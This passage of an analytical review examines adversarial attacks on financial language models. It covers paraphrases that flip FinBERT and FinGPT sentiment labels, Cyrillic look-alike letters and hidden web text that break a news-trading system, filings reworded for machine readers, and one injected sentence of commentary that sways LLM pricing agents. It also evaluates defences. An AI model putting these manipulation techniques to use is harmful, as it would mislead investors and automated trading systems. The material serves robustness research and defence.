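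An independent rerun gives better support for the FinBERT figures. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, drew 200 PhraseBank sentences on which all annotators had agreed and kept the 190 that FinBERT classified correctly. They used Leippold and Can Türetken's attack to generate paraphrases, and got usable ones for 185 sentences. Searching up to 25 paraphrases per sentence, they found one that changed FinBERT's label in about 31% of cases, very close to the 30% in the review. Losing 31% of its correct answers would take FinBERT from 97.2% to about 67%, not far from the reported 71.0%. The starting figure is also plausible, because Karaoglu and Gowda measured exactly 97.2% for FinBERT on the unanimous sentences. They also measured 98.7% for FinGPT, close to the reported 99.2%. But Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari attacked only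 FinBERT, so the review is the only source for FinGPT's fall to 78.5%.

Can Türetken's thesis measures the damage by mean absolute error, which accounts for the size of each change. If negative, neutral and positive count as −1, 0 and +1, a change from positive to neutral is an error of 1 and a full reversal an error of 2. The highest values were 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. On this scale, an average of 0.67 could mean two-thirds of the sentences moved one step or one-third reversed completely.

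The two models fail in different ways. When an attack changed FinGPT's label, the new label was usually neutral. 35% of its positive labels on the tweets and 36% on SEntFiN became neutral, while changes from positive to negative stayed below 11% on every data set. FinBERT's labels moved between positive and neutral in both directions, and switched between positive and negative more often than FinGPT's did. The review reports that over 20% changed from positive to negative on the PhraseBank, but doesn't make clear whether this is a share of the changed labels or of the positive sentences.

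tommijohnsen argues that FinGPT's failures are less dangerous for a trader, because a neutral label cancels a position, while a reversed label puts money on the wrong side. These failures are also weaker evidence that the model made a mistake, because the PhraseBank annotators often disagreed about whether a sentence was positive or neutral.

### Why does the wording matter so much?

According to the review, the researchers found three recurring weaknesses. Both models make mistakes when a sentence gives two figures without a word such as "rose" or "down" to compare them. FinBERT can also mislabel a reduction in something bad. It correctly labels a sentence positive if a company's loss "narrowed", but labels it negative if the loss "fell". Finally, a single word can outweigh its context. If a company expects its sales "to fall between" two amounts, FinBERT labels the forecast negative, although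 the phrase only gives a range.

The falling loss is the most revealing of these, because FinBERT was supposed to improve on dictionaries by learning from labelled examples how words combine. Apparently it learned this for only some of the verbs used for a shrinking loss. If its training sentences often described losses as narrowing and seldom as falling, the model could do well on the benchmark without learning the general rule that a smaller loss is good news.

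This explanation is likely but incomplete. The review's lead example rewords "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" as "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million," which a sentiment model classifies as neutral. The paraphrase still contains two words that indicate a rise, "increased" and "up", so a missing direction word can't be the reason for the error. The model may have depended on "rose" together with a percentage, or on the word order, or the original may have been close to the threshold.

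In the table, FinBERT changed its label on 30% of the PhraseBank sentences, which it had trained on, but on half or more of the sentences from the two other collections. This is evidence against tommijohnsen's conclusion that the drop on the PhraseBank is especially damning because FinBERT had trained on it. Training on a sentence probably makes a model more confident about it and close variants of it, which gives some protection. A trading system mostly receives sentences it has never trained on, so the higher rates may be more relevant.

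Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a way to combine confidence and sensitivity in one number. Let γ be the distance between FinBERT's representation of a sentence and the point at which the label would change. Let √Σ be the furthest that a paraphrase can push the representation towards that point per unit of change in meaning. A second model, Sentence-BERT, measures the change in meaning. Their index of how hard a sentence is to flip is

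Z = γ / √Σ

In a simplified, linear version of the problem, a paraphrase can flip the label if its change in meaning exceeds Z, the sentence's distance from the boundary (γ) divided by its sensitivity (√Σ). A sentence with γ = 2 and √Σ = 4 has Z = 0.5. A sentence twice as far from the boundary but four times as sensitive has Z = 4/16 = 0.25, so it is easier to flip even though FinBERT is more confident about it. Success rates alone, like those for the tweet attack on Stocknet, cannot separate the effects of distance and sensitivity.

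Given one sentence that flipped and one that did not, the index ranked the first as more fragile about 91% of the time. But the researchers calculated this version of the index from the same paraphrases whose effects it was meant to predict, so the test was easier than forecasting from the original sentence alone. They also report a correlation of 0.58, across 184 sentences, between the index and the smallest change that flipped a sentence. That sample size is hard to reconcile with their search, which flipped only about 39% of 185 sentences even when it used every paraphrase.

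Two of their other results suggest that the Zurich attack may be missing paraphrases that would work. The linear theory predicted that about 97% of the sentences could be flipped at the largest change in meaning they considered. The researchers acknowledge that the theory exaggerates, but the paraphrases also covered very little of the range that mattered for the label, so when no paraphrase in a small set works, a different one still might. The paraphrases could also typically move FinBERT's representation about five times as far in its most sensitive direction as in the direction that changes the label. The similarity ratio ranks paraphrases by the overall shift, so an attacker who targeted the label directly might succeed more often.

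### Do the paraphrases keep the meaning?

These results assume that the reworded sentences keep their meaning. In the Zurich attack, according to the review, GPT-4o writes the paraphrases, measures their similarity to the originals and checks that the sentiment is unchanged. The review mentions no check by human readers. GPT-4o is probably a better judge of financial sentences than the word vectors behind the tweet attack, but any blind spot it has would affect all three steps.

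The operating-profit example shows how hard it can be to judge whether a rewording preserves meaning. The paraphrase drops "10 percent", but no information is lost because readers can calculate the increase from the two amounts (566 is 9.9% more than 515). The emphasis changes a little because the original states the growth rate outright, but few investors would call the paraphrase neutral. "Sales are expected to fall between" is a less fair test, because a human skimming the sentence could also misread "expected to fall". Saying that a loss "fell" instead of narrowed seems entirely fair.

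Automatic checks can let much worse paraphrases through. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a paraphrasing model to fool a sentiment classifier on the PhraseBank. During training, a paraphrase earned a reward for lowering the classifier's confidence in the right label, but only if separate programs found that it did not contradict the original, had a similar embedding and was acceptable English. The researchers also had to ban additions such as "however" at the start or end of a sentence, because the model could use them to soften almost any statement.

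One of their successful examples starts from "The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million." The classifier labelled this negative but labelled six paraphrases of it neutral. Four of the six damage the earlier figure. One of these, "Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.", passed every test even though it compares 49.8 million euros with 59 euros and so loses the original meaning. The other two keep both amounts and only replace "decreased" with "were limited". A careful reader can still work out from these that sales fell by 17%, so the classifier is wrong to call them neutral.

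Attacks with more freedom to change a text tend to succeed more often, but it is less certain that they preserve its meaning. Liu and colleagues found that a standard synonym-swapping program worked against FinBERT on only 6% to 8% of PhraseBank sentences. The low rate may mean that financial prose has few safe synonyms, or that the program was poorly tuned. GPT-4o, which could rephrase whole sentences, reached 30%. Liu and colleagues' own ChameleonAttack reached 92% to 93% on the same data, but it adds new text after the sentence instead of rewording it. They call the attack "semantics-preserving" because a second model turns the added words into fluent prose, but fluent text could still be relevant to an investor. Their success rate counts changes in the model's response even if a human would also judge the longer text differently, so it doesn't measure how often FinBERT misjudges a true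 paraphrase.

Karaoglu and Gowda's clean-text results allow a rough estimate of how much of the Zurich result could disappear if people checked the paraphrases. FinBERT was right on 97.2% of the unanimous sentences and 89.0% of the full set, which means about 82% on the sentences where at least one annotator dissented. If rewording turned every clear sentence into a disputed one, FinBERT's accuracy would fall by about 15 points without any adversarial effect. The reported drop was 26 points, so even then ambiguity would explain a little over half of it. The assumption is surely too pessimistic for paraphrases as close as the operating-profit example.

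In a simple, inexpensive direct test, several annotators with a financial background would label the successful paraphrases without seeing the originals, along with an equal number of paraphrases that failed to change the model's label. If the annotators labeled the successful ones neutral much more often, the attack would be working partly by finding ambiguous sentences. Until then, a fair reading is that meaning-preserving paraphrases can change FinBERT's label on a substantial minority of sentences, probably fewer than 30% on the PhraseBank.

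### Would ordinary rewording do the same?

An attack changes labels more often than ordinary rewording does, because an attacker keeps the worst of many paraphrases, whereas a journalist writes only one and isn't trying to fool anybody. When Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari picked four paraphrases per sentence at random, at least one of the four changed FinBERT's label for about 11% of the sentences. A single random paraphrase must then change between about 3% of the labels, if only one of the four works on each of those sentences, and 11%, if all four do.

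FinBERT seems to give the same label to at least eight out of nine ordinary paraphrases of familiar sentences on which annotators agreed unanimously. That is much less alarming than either newsletter suggests. According to klementoninvesting, the experiment shows that such models are "incredibly sensitive to small changes in the language used by a journalist", and tommijohnsen calls the failures the dominant behaviour of these classifiers once their input drifts from the training data. FinBERT could well do worse on tweets and unfamiliar news, where the attack was also more successful. Accidental rewording produces scattered errors that partly cancel when a system averages many stories, but an attacker can push all the errors in the same direction.

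Spelling errors and other random damage test a model in a different way. Balakrishnan, Fang and Zhu (2022), in *Exploring Robustness of Prefix Tuning in Noisy Data*, corrupted PhraseBank sentences with typing mistakes, stray characters, missing words and errors typical of scanning software. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model, with prefix tuning, which freezes the model and trains only a small set of added numbers. With typing mistakes in half of the words, the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT fell by about 3%, compared with 6% for the prefix-tuned version. Scanning errors at the same level lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by about 11%.

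Comparing these small losses with FinBERT's collapse under paraphrase doesn't show that deliberately chosen words do far more harm than random ones. Balakrishnan and colleagues corrupted the sentences used for training and validation, then tested the models on clean text. They measured how well a model learns from messy examples, which is little evidence of how a well-trained model handles a messy sentence.

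In one test, the researchers replaced words in the training sentences with their opposites but kept the old labels. The fine-tuned BERT's accuracy fell by 14%, and its F1 score, which here gives more weight to the rarer positive and negative sentences, fell by 27%. A model trained on sentences that pair "increase" with a negative label will use that association later. Ordinary training data don't contain such deliberate errors, but they have accidental gaps, such as describing losses as narrowing but never as falling.

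### What a private model inherits from a public one

A trading firm is unlikely to use FinBERT exactly as downloaded. It may fine-tune the model further on its own labelled news, and an outsider then cannot inspect the embeddings that the Zurich attack needs. The outsider can still build the attack on the public version of FinBERT and hope that it also works on the firm's version.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, studied whether fine-tuned models share their parent models' weaknesses. They traced which text classifiers on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, were fine-tuned from which others, then ran six existing attacks on 20 models and 10 parent-and-child chains, using four data sets. On average the attacks succeeded 52.7% of the time. Of the altered texts that fooled a parent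 model, 71.3% also fooled the model fine-tuned from it.

Fine-tuning did not generally make the models safer. It increased the attack success rate by an average of 12.6% among models with the BERT design, which FinBERT shares, though it made models with a related design called Electra more robust. Qin and colleagues report no finance-specific result, but if their transfer rate applied to the Zurich paraphrases, the 30% success rate on FinBERT would fall to about 21% on a firm's private fine-tuned version. The real figure could be lower, because paraphrases chosen for their effect on one model's embeddings may depend more on that model's details than misspelled or substituted words do.

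Retraining can also help defend against this weakness if the firm chooses examples that target it. Leippold and Can Türetken suggest fine-tuning a classifier on the paraphrases that fooled it, combining models of different designs, or converting sentences to a standard form before scoring them. Training on paraphrases would fill gaps such as the missing "fell", provided someone first checks that each paraphrase's original label is still correct. Without that check, a classifier trained on the damaged net-sales sentences would learn to ignore a missing "million".

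## What happens when human readers cannot see the change?

The altered tweets and paraphrases described so far differ visibly from the originals, so readers can always dispute whether the meaning is the same. Other attacks avoid this problem by changing a headline in ways that don't affect how it looks. A human reader draws the same conclusion as before, and any change in the model's output comes from something the reader cannot see.

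### One page, two texts

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers, one for each character. Nearly all modern software uses Unicode, a standard that assigns numbers to the characters of the world's writing systems. To display text, software looks up each number in a font and draws the corresponding shape. A language model receives only the numbers, not the shapes that a person sees.

The Latin capital A and the Cyrillic capital A look identical in most fonts, but they are separate characters with different numbers in Unicode. A company name with one Cyrillic letter in it therefore looks normal to an investor, but a computer treats it as a different name. Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer divides it into familiar words and parts of words. A Cyrillic letter in the middle of a well-known name can force the tokenizer to break the name into rare fragments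 or substitute a marker for unknown text.

Web pages can also contain text that readers don't see, because a page's file can include instructions that hide some of its words. Websites have ordinary uses for this, such as menus that stay closed until a visitor clicks on them. But a program that collects headlines may copy the words from the file without checking which ones a browser would display.

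### Earlier attacks

Spammers and phishers used such tricks before researchers studied them. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) swapped characters for similar-looking ones, which cut the performance of language-processing models by up to 82%, while people had little or no trouble with the altered text. Many of the replacements were only roughly similar, so a reader could still notice them.

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used changes that leave no visible trace: look-alike letters, invisible characters, and control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen. In black-box tests on eight models, three of them commercial services, a single change could noticeably impair a vulnerable model, and three were enough to make most of the models useless.

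Two of the tested tasks resemble steps in a news-trading system: recognising names, including company names, and classifying the emotion in a text. With up to five changes per text, the best attacks produced the label the attacker wanted in 90.2% of cases for names and 79.2% for emotions. The success criterion for names was lenient, because an attack counted if any fragment of the sentence received the wanted label.

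Invisible characters had no effect on either model, probably because the tokenizers ignored them. FinBERT would probably ignore them too, since all three models belong to the BERT family. Look-alike letters are harder for a tokenizer to ignore because they replace real letters.

Boucher and colleagues also suggested that a dishonest company could use their method to disguise bad news in its filings so that analysts' search engines fail to find it. They did not test this. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode* describes their later work, which used the same gap between stored and displayed text against Google Search and Bing's GPT-4 chatbot.

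An invisible change helps an attacker only if it reaches the victim intact. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested this for text messages and found that look-alike and invisible characters survived transmission and displayed identically on Android phones and iPhones.

### Losing the company

Rizvani and colleagues applied these ideas to their ten-company trading system. In one test, they replaced letters in a company's name with Cyrillic look-alikes. In another, they left the name unchanged and added a hidden phrase about losses and layoffs to the headline. They began with FinBERT, then substituted nine other language models, none newer than August 2025.

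In the table, a sentiment score counts as reversed only if it switched between positive and negative. FinLLaMA is another model adapted to finance, and "4o-mini-high" is the paper's label, probably for OpenAI's o4-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Right company, clean headline (%) | Right company, look-alike letters (%) | Sentiment reversed by hidden text (%) | Average change in sentiment with hidden text |
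|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7 | 88.4 | 40.0 | −0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 94.5 | 50.0 | 43.0 | −0.10 |
| o3 Pro | 95.0 | 46.4 | 86.4 | −1.01 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 36.0 | 45.0 | −0.04 |
| 4o-mini-high | 94.4 | 35.7 | 80.7 | −0.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.4 | 14.1 | 46.0 | +0.02 |
| FinGPT | 93.2 | 12.8 | 84.0 | −0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3 | 12.1 | 86.0 | −0.52 |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9 | 11.2 | 85.0 | −0.45 |
| FinBERT system | 90.0 | 0.9 | 65.6 | −1.03 |

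The largest drop, from 90.0% to 0.9%, comes from a separate large language model, not FinBERT. FinBERT returns only sentiment labels, so this second model matched the headlines to companies. Its prompt listed the ten tickers and instructed it to answer "unrecognized" if it found no confident match.

The paper does not identify this model. Its appendix lists a second copy of GPT-4o-mini, named ChatGPT, without separate results, so this may be the model. If so, the same model matched 14.1% of the altered headlines in one set-up and 0.9% in another, and small details of the set-up matter a good deal.

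The 90.0% for clean headlines is also odd, because the researchers write that they checked about 7,000 matches by hand and found every one correct. Some of the headlines may never have named the company, since a news vendor's search for a company also returns stories that mention it only in the body of the article. For those headlines, "unrecognized" is the right answer, even if it counts as a miss in the table. If so, the attack broke practically every match it could have broken.

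Look-alike letters barely changed FinBERT's sentiment scores, but the only evidence is nine headlines about Nvidia from 1 August 2024. The average score rose from 0.50 to 0.54. The largest change in any one headline was 0.22, and none switched between positive and negative. The small effect is plausible because the attack altered only the company's name, not the words that carry the good or bad news.

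The matching model linked eight of the nine original headlines to Nvidia but none of the altered ones. The system would therefore have discarded FinBERT's scores for the altered headlines, although the scores were good, and treated Nvidia as having no news that day.

### Reversing the score

A headline with hidden text is still matched to the right company, but it gets the wrong score. This can turn good news into bad news, whereas look-alike letters can only remove good news. On the same nine Nvidia headlines, the hidden phrase lowered FinBERT's average score from 0.50 to −0.89. Seven scores changed from positive to negative, and the two that were already negative fell further.

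The results for the chat models are harder to interpret. These models scored each headline −1, 0 or +1, so a change from positive to negative lowers the score by 2. If 40% of o3's scores changed this way, its average should have fallen by about 0.8, which is close to the reported 0.90. GPT-5's 43% reversal rate should have lowered its average by about 0.86, but the reported fall is only 0.10. GPT-4o-mini's average rose slightly, although 46% of its scores reversed.

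Many of these scores may have changed from negative to positive, which a phrase about losses and layoffs should not cause. If so, the models were reacting more to the clutter in their input than to the false claim. Alternatively, the researchers may have calculated the two columns on different scales.

It also isn't clear which headlines the reversal rates cover. A neutral score cannot reverse under the definition used, so a rate of 86% over all headlines would mean that at least 86% of them started out positive or negative. Most sentences in the Financial PhraseBank are neutral, so the rates may leave out neutral headlines. They certainly leave out changes from positive to neutral, which could cancel a purchase. I trust the ranking of the models on hidden text much less than the ranking on look-alike letters.

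### Do more capable models resist better?

On average, the general-purpose models did better than the financial ones. With look-alike letters, the seven general models still matched 40% of the headlines, compared with 12% for FinGPT and FinLLaMA. Hidden text reversed 61% of the general models' scores and 78% of the scores from the three financial models.

The size of FinGPT and FinLLaMA may explain the difference better than their financial training. Both are small models, with six and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model from Google, did about as badly in both tests, so financial training is not necessarily the cause.

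Rizvani and colleagues attribute o3's success to its ability to reason. OpenAI trained o3 to work through a problem in steps before answering, and the researchers believe it recognised the Cyrillic letters and corrected them. But o3 Pro, OpenAI's version of o3 that spends longer on each answer, matched only 46.4% of the altered headlines, compared with 88.4% for o3. Hidden text also reversed o3 Pro's scores more than twice as often as o3's. GPT-5, which came out after both, fell between them in both tests, so capability alone doesn't explain which models resist the attacks.

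The prompt may explain part of the gap in matching. A model that detected foreign letters in "Nvidia" could have reported no confident match because of them. That would be a sensible response to a tampered headline, but the test counts it as a failure, and the published percentages do not separate it from a failure to identify the company. The researchers report that changing the order of the companies or the output format did not affect their key results, but they did not try a prompt that warned the model about unusual characters.

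A warning that the text contained disguised characters might have helped. *The Lies Characters Tell* (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to work out which characters in a disguised tweet should be Latin letters. The restored tweets had an average similarity to the originals of 0.96 out of 1. A second method replaced every non-Latin character with a blank for the model to fill in, and reached 0.91.

The same model matched only 14.1% of the altered headlines in the trading system, where its task did not include repairing the spelling. The two results are not directly comparable, because a tweet can score 0.96 even if one name in it is still wrong. Still, they suggest that GPT-4o-mini could have undone more of the attack than it did.

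All ten models are now more than a year old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current models. The weakness remained in May 2026, when *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reported that popular language models recognise many look-alike characters but miss others. Most of them missed a stand-in for the digit 7 that people can read easily. Missing a digit could do more harm in financial text than missing a letter, because a model can often guess a letter from the rest of the word but cannot guess a digit from the rest of a profit figure.

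### Cleaning the text first

The obvious defence is to repair the text before a model receives it. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small program that finds Cyrillic look-alikes in a headline and changes them back to Latin letters. It reversed every substitution they tested and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. It was almost certain to succeed because it applies the attack's own list of substitutions backwards. Still, it shows that a small, fast program can repair the names that most of the ten models failed to recognise. It does not remove hidden text, and they tested no program that does.

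They argue that no cleaning program can be complete. Cyrillic is only one source of look-alikes, and some are ordinary punctuation. A vertical bar can pass for a lowercase L, but genuine headlines also use vertical bars as separators, so a program that replaced them all would damage those headlines. Unicode's standard clean-up procedure, called normalization, doesn't solve the problem either, because it treats look-alike Latin and Cyrillic letters as different characters.

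Hidden text is also hard to filter because a filter for one hiding method may miss another. A page can tell the browser to omit a phrase, or display it too small or too faint to read. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, by Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, describes another method, in which a web page supplies its own font so that the shapes on the screen do not match the stored characters.

A more general solution is to give the model what a person would see. Boucher and colleagues tried this by drawing each text as an image and converting it back into text with optical character recognition (OCR), the software that reads scanned documents. When they used this to protect a translation model, it stopped every attack that relied on invisible, reordering or deleting characters, and most of those that used look-alike letters. But OCR also makes mistakes, and the quality of translations from unaltered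 text fell by 6.2%. For a trading system, even a rare mistake could be expensive if it changed a digit.

Largely the same team later got around this defence in *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) by adding small accent marks that confuse OCR but that people can easily read past. With five marks per text, the accuracy of an OCR-protected detector of abusive comments fell from 87.6% to 31.8%. Because the marks are visible, this attack lacks the main advantage of the invisible methods.

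A trading system may not need to clean text perfectly if it can detect that something is wrong. There is rarely a good reason to mix Latin and Cyrillic letters within one word of an English headline, and a large difference between the words in a page's file and the words on the screen is also suspicious. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors store both versions so that someone can compare them later.

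If the system discards a suspicious headline, the look-alike attack has still succeeded, because its purpose was to remove a piece of news. The system has to repair the text or pass it to a person while the news is still useful.

### A failure of understanding or of preparation?

With hidden text, the main mistake is in preparing the input, which includes words that no visitor to the page could see. FinBERT's negative score is a defensible response to the hidden phrase, a planted claim that would also make a human analyst more pessimistic if they received it in plain text. FinBERT's trouble with a loss that "fell" is different because the model had the right text and interpreted it incorrectly.

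The chat models' errors are a little harder to excuse. The researchers write that none of their prompts mentioned web code, but their published sentiment prompt includes a note that headlines may contain it. If the model received the display instructions along with the hidden phrase, it had enough information to work out that people would not see the phrase, though the prompt never asked it to ignore such text. The researchers could test how much the hiding matters by scoring the same headlines with the phrase in plain view. If the scores came out the same, the models were treating hidden and visible words alike.

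Poor text preparation causes the problem with look-alike letters, but the model is partly at fault too. A person recognises the name by its shape, which the model never receives, so the system loses useful information before the model starts. But enough information remained for o3 to identify the company in most of the altered headlines, so the other models' failures are partly failures of understanding. A trading firm would do better to fix the preparation, because a short program can reverse a known substitution, while o3 Pro's results show that paying for a stronger model may not help.

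## Are language models that read filings and reports swayed by wording?

Nie, Kong and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Financial Applications* that large language models have "enhanced resilience to adversarial attacks" on financial sentiment analysis because they understand context more broadly. If they are right, an investor could avoid many of the errors described so far by replacing FinBERT with a larger model.

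Nie and colleagues' only evidence for the claim is Leippold's experiment, in which GPT-3 was used to replace negative words with synonyms and FinBERT handled the changes better than a word count did. Their survey classes BERT and FinBERT as large language models, so the claim holds under that definition. But FinBERT is tiny by today's standards, and the only large model in the experiment, GPT-3, was used to write the replacements, not tested against them. The experiment showed only that FinBERT resists edits aimed at a word list, which is not evidence about whether wording sways a chat model's written judgement of a company. In the next part of the survey, Nie and colleagues cite the same paper for the "susceptibility" of financial sentiment analysis to such attacks.

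The later Zurich attack gives slightly better support, because FinGPT was somewhat more robust than the smaller FinBERT. But FinGPT changed its label on more than a fifth of the PhraseBank sentences. A language model used as an analyst may also have to read a whole annual report, and tests on single sentences don't establish how it will respond to one.

### Companies already write for software

This kind of weakness matters more if companies have a reason to exploit it, and they have adapted their wording to software before. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, estimated the automated share of a company's readership from how often programs downloaded its filings and how much of its stock belonged to investors equipped to use AI. Companies with more machine readers wrote filings that were easier for software to process and toned down language that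 algorithms score as negative.

This correlation could arise because companies with many automated readers had better news to report. To test this, Cao and colleagues looked at two changes in how machines read text, the publication of Loughran and McDonald's finance-specific word lists in 2011 and the release of BERT in 2018. The results around both events support the view that machine readership caused the drop in measured negative sentiment. The relationship was also stronger among companies that needed outside financing, which gain more from a good score, and among those with a low risk of lawsuits, which can soften their language more safely. In an earlier version of the paper, Cao and colleagues also reported that companies avoided words that algorithms count as negative more than words that strike human readers as negative, a difference that better news alone would not explain.

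Other explanations are harder to exclude. Lawyers and press officers could have learned from the 2011 lists which words sound bad to investors in general, in which case some of the rewriting was for human readers. The 2018 event is also harder to interpret, because BERT has no published list of words to avoid. The study measures what companies wrote, so it doesn't show that any investor's model produced a wrong result.

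According to PwC's *When AI becomes the reader* (2026), 62% of investors now use AI to analyse filings and transcripts of earnings calls, where executives present results and take questions. The Austrian university USTP's *Study* of AI-optimised reporting classified more than 24,000 sources that GPT-4o and GPT-5 had used. In 85% of cases the models relied on the companies' own content, and only 3% of the sources were media reports. A company's wording therefore has a good chance of reaching the model without a journalist in between.

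Companies also use language models to write disclosures. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 60% of investor-relations staff used AI at work, and an estimate that AI produced up to 4.5% of new disclosure text in 2024.

Advisers now sell guidance on writing for language models, such as DFIN's *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026). Much of it is harmless. Romanek's *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters* recommends clean file formats, consistent data tags and links between tables and footnotes, which help a model find the right figure. It also tells companies to keep their earnings calls "human and honest." In the USTP research, reports published as web pages were three times as likely to appear in chatbot answers, so format alone can determine whether a model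 uses a company's report.

Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) makes the more serious allegation that some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. The article names no such company. Its main example is a class that Bradford Levy teaches at the University of Chicago, in which students try to get a more favourable answer from a model by reordering the paragraphs of a 10-K, the annual report that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, without rewriting anything. According to the article, this works because some models are less likely to use material in the middle of a document. The students' success is some reason to think that companies could do the same, but without published numbers we can't tell how often the method works.

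It is hard to measure how much companies tailor real filings to algorithms. *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) used ChatGPT and Gemini to score the management discussions in 80 filings, from 20 large companies between 2021 and 2024, for signs of such tailoring. If careful wording can sway language models, it may also sway the models doing the scoring.

### Changing the tone of an earnings call

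The closest experiment to rewriting a company report is in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (Matera, 2025), which uses the executives' prepared remarks from 35,203 earnings-call transcripts from 5,370 American companies. The remarks average about 3,000 words. Matera had a large language model rewrite them to be, for example, more optimistic or more uncertain, without changing the quantitative content.

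FinBERT then converted both versions into embeddings, and a statistical model trained on past calls used each embedding to predict what human analysts would forecast for the company's earnings. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the new wording. Making the remarks more optimistic, without adding any figures, raised the predicted forecast by about 35 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the share price. For a $100 share, that is 35 cents of earnings per share, which would raise a predicted forecast of $5 to $5.35.

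These results show that a FinBERT-based system responds to tone in a text much longer than a headline. They are weaker evidence about a chat model asked for its opinion, because Matera trained his system to imitate human analysts. If analysts are too easily impressed by a confident executive, a system that imitates them well should show the same bias.

It's also unclear whether the system made a mistake. When executives choose their own words, their optimism can be evidence of something they know but haven't put into numbers. Matera ran the same rewritten texts through a model trained to predict the earnings companies later achieved, and optimism raised that prediction too, by about 26 basis points. On these figures, roughly three-quarters of the analysts' response to tone was justified, and the remaining 9 basis points were overreaction. The split is approximate, since the paper gives the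 same figure for the effect of confidence on later earnings, which may be a misprint.

A change of tone therefore doesn't clearly meet the definition of an adversarial example. But tone is useful evidence only if executives don't choose it to influence the reader's software. The companies that Cao and colleagues studied had begun to do that, and a model trained on older calls would give too much weight to their optimism.

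### Rewording the question

Several studies have changed the wording of the analyst's question while keeping the evidence the same. A company can't use this as an attack because the investor writes the question, but it shows how strongly a model's conclusion depends on the evidence.

*FinForesight* (2026) tested systems built on GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that gather material and make financial forecasts. Rephrasing the question without changing its meaning led to a materially different prediction in 17% to 24% of cases. Small changes to numbers, such as using different units or fewer decimal places, did so in 7% to 9%. Yet the systems' average scores barely changed, moving by less than 0.0026. The changes evidently made about as many predictions better as worse, so a developer who checked only the average would miss the effect of wording.

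Some of these predictions would probably have changed anyway, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. In another forecasting study, discussed below, running a small model again moved 12% of its forecasts to the other side of 50%. If the systems in *FinForesight* varied as much between runs, rephrasing accounts for perhaps half of the changes, and the numerical edits may have had no effect.

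*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) found that wording mattered much less. Seven models recommended how much of a household's money to put into stocks, and their advice shifted by 12 to 20 percentage points when the same household reported a different tolerance for risk. Rewording the prompt changed the size of that shift by at most 2.5 points, and the change was statistically distinguishable from zero in only 5 of the 21 comparisons.

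The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A household's 0-to-10 risk rating is an explicit number that bears directly on the advice, and it strongly affected what the models recommended. With everything else equal, they recommended 48 to 72 points more in stocks to a household at 10 than to one at 0. A forecast has no such number to rely on, so small influences can decide it. The advice study also reports average swings, which could hide changes in individual recommendations, as the average score did in *FinForesight*.

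An analyst's work involves both reporting facts and making judgments. Wording should have little effect on a model's answer about whether debt rose last year, but more on its judgment of whether the company's prospects are good.

### One line of commentary

The clearest evidence that input wording can sway current types of chat model comes from pricing. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated markets in which two or three firms each let a language model set the price of a product. Every round, the model received recent prices and its own profits and chose a new price. The researchers then changed how one firm's model received the market data by writing prices differently ("147 cents" for 1.47), listing the firms in another order, or adding a sentence such as "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand."

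None of these edits changed the market. Demand followed a fixed formula throughout, and according to Lee and Park the model already had its parameters, so a comment about weakening demand gave it no reason to charge less. They measured the outcome with the index

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means the firms earn what they would under ordinary competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopoly. A value below 0 means they undercut each other so much that they earn less than they would under ordinary competition. Each simulation had 300 rounds, and the index covers the last 50. The table gives the averages for three commercial models in markets with two firms.

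| Change to one firm's input | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Prices written as words | −0.24 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Firms listed by price | 0.07 | −0.06 | 0.42 |
| Comment that the market is stagnating | −1.95 | −1.88 | −0.41 |
| Comment that the market is stabilizing | −1.89 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

The comment about stagnation turned healthy profits into very poor ones with all three models. The effects of format and order are much less certain. Most are smaller, and chance could explain them because they come from five runs with widely varying results.

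GPT-4o-mini did almost as badly when the comment called the market stable as when it called the market stagnant, which is hard to explain as a response to bad news. It may have reacted to any comment on the state of the market. GPT-4o and Haiku distinguished between the two descriptions.

Lee and Park tested neutral sentences on three small open models to see whether any added sentence would have an effect. None of the nine neutral comparisons showed a statistically significant effect, while the stagnation comment had one on all three models. Larger models were not reliably less affected. Across four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model, from smallest to largest, the effect of the comment was 0.72, 1.39, 0.45 and 0.35. For Meta's Llama, it was 2.76 for the small version and 1.88 for one almost nine times the size.

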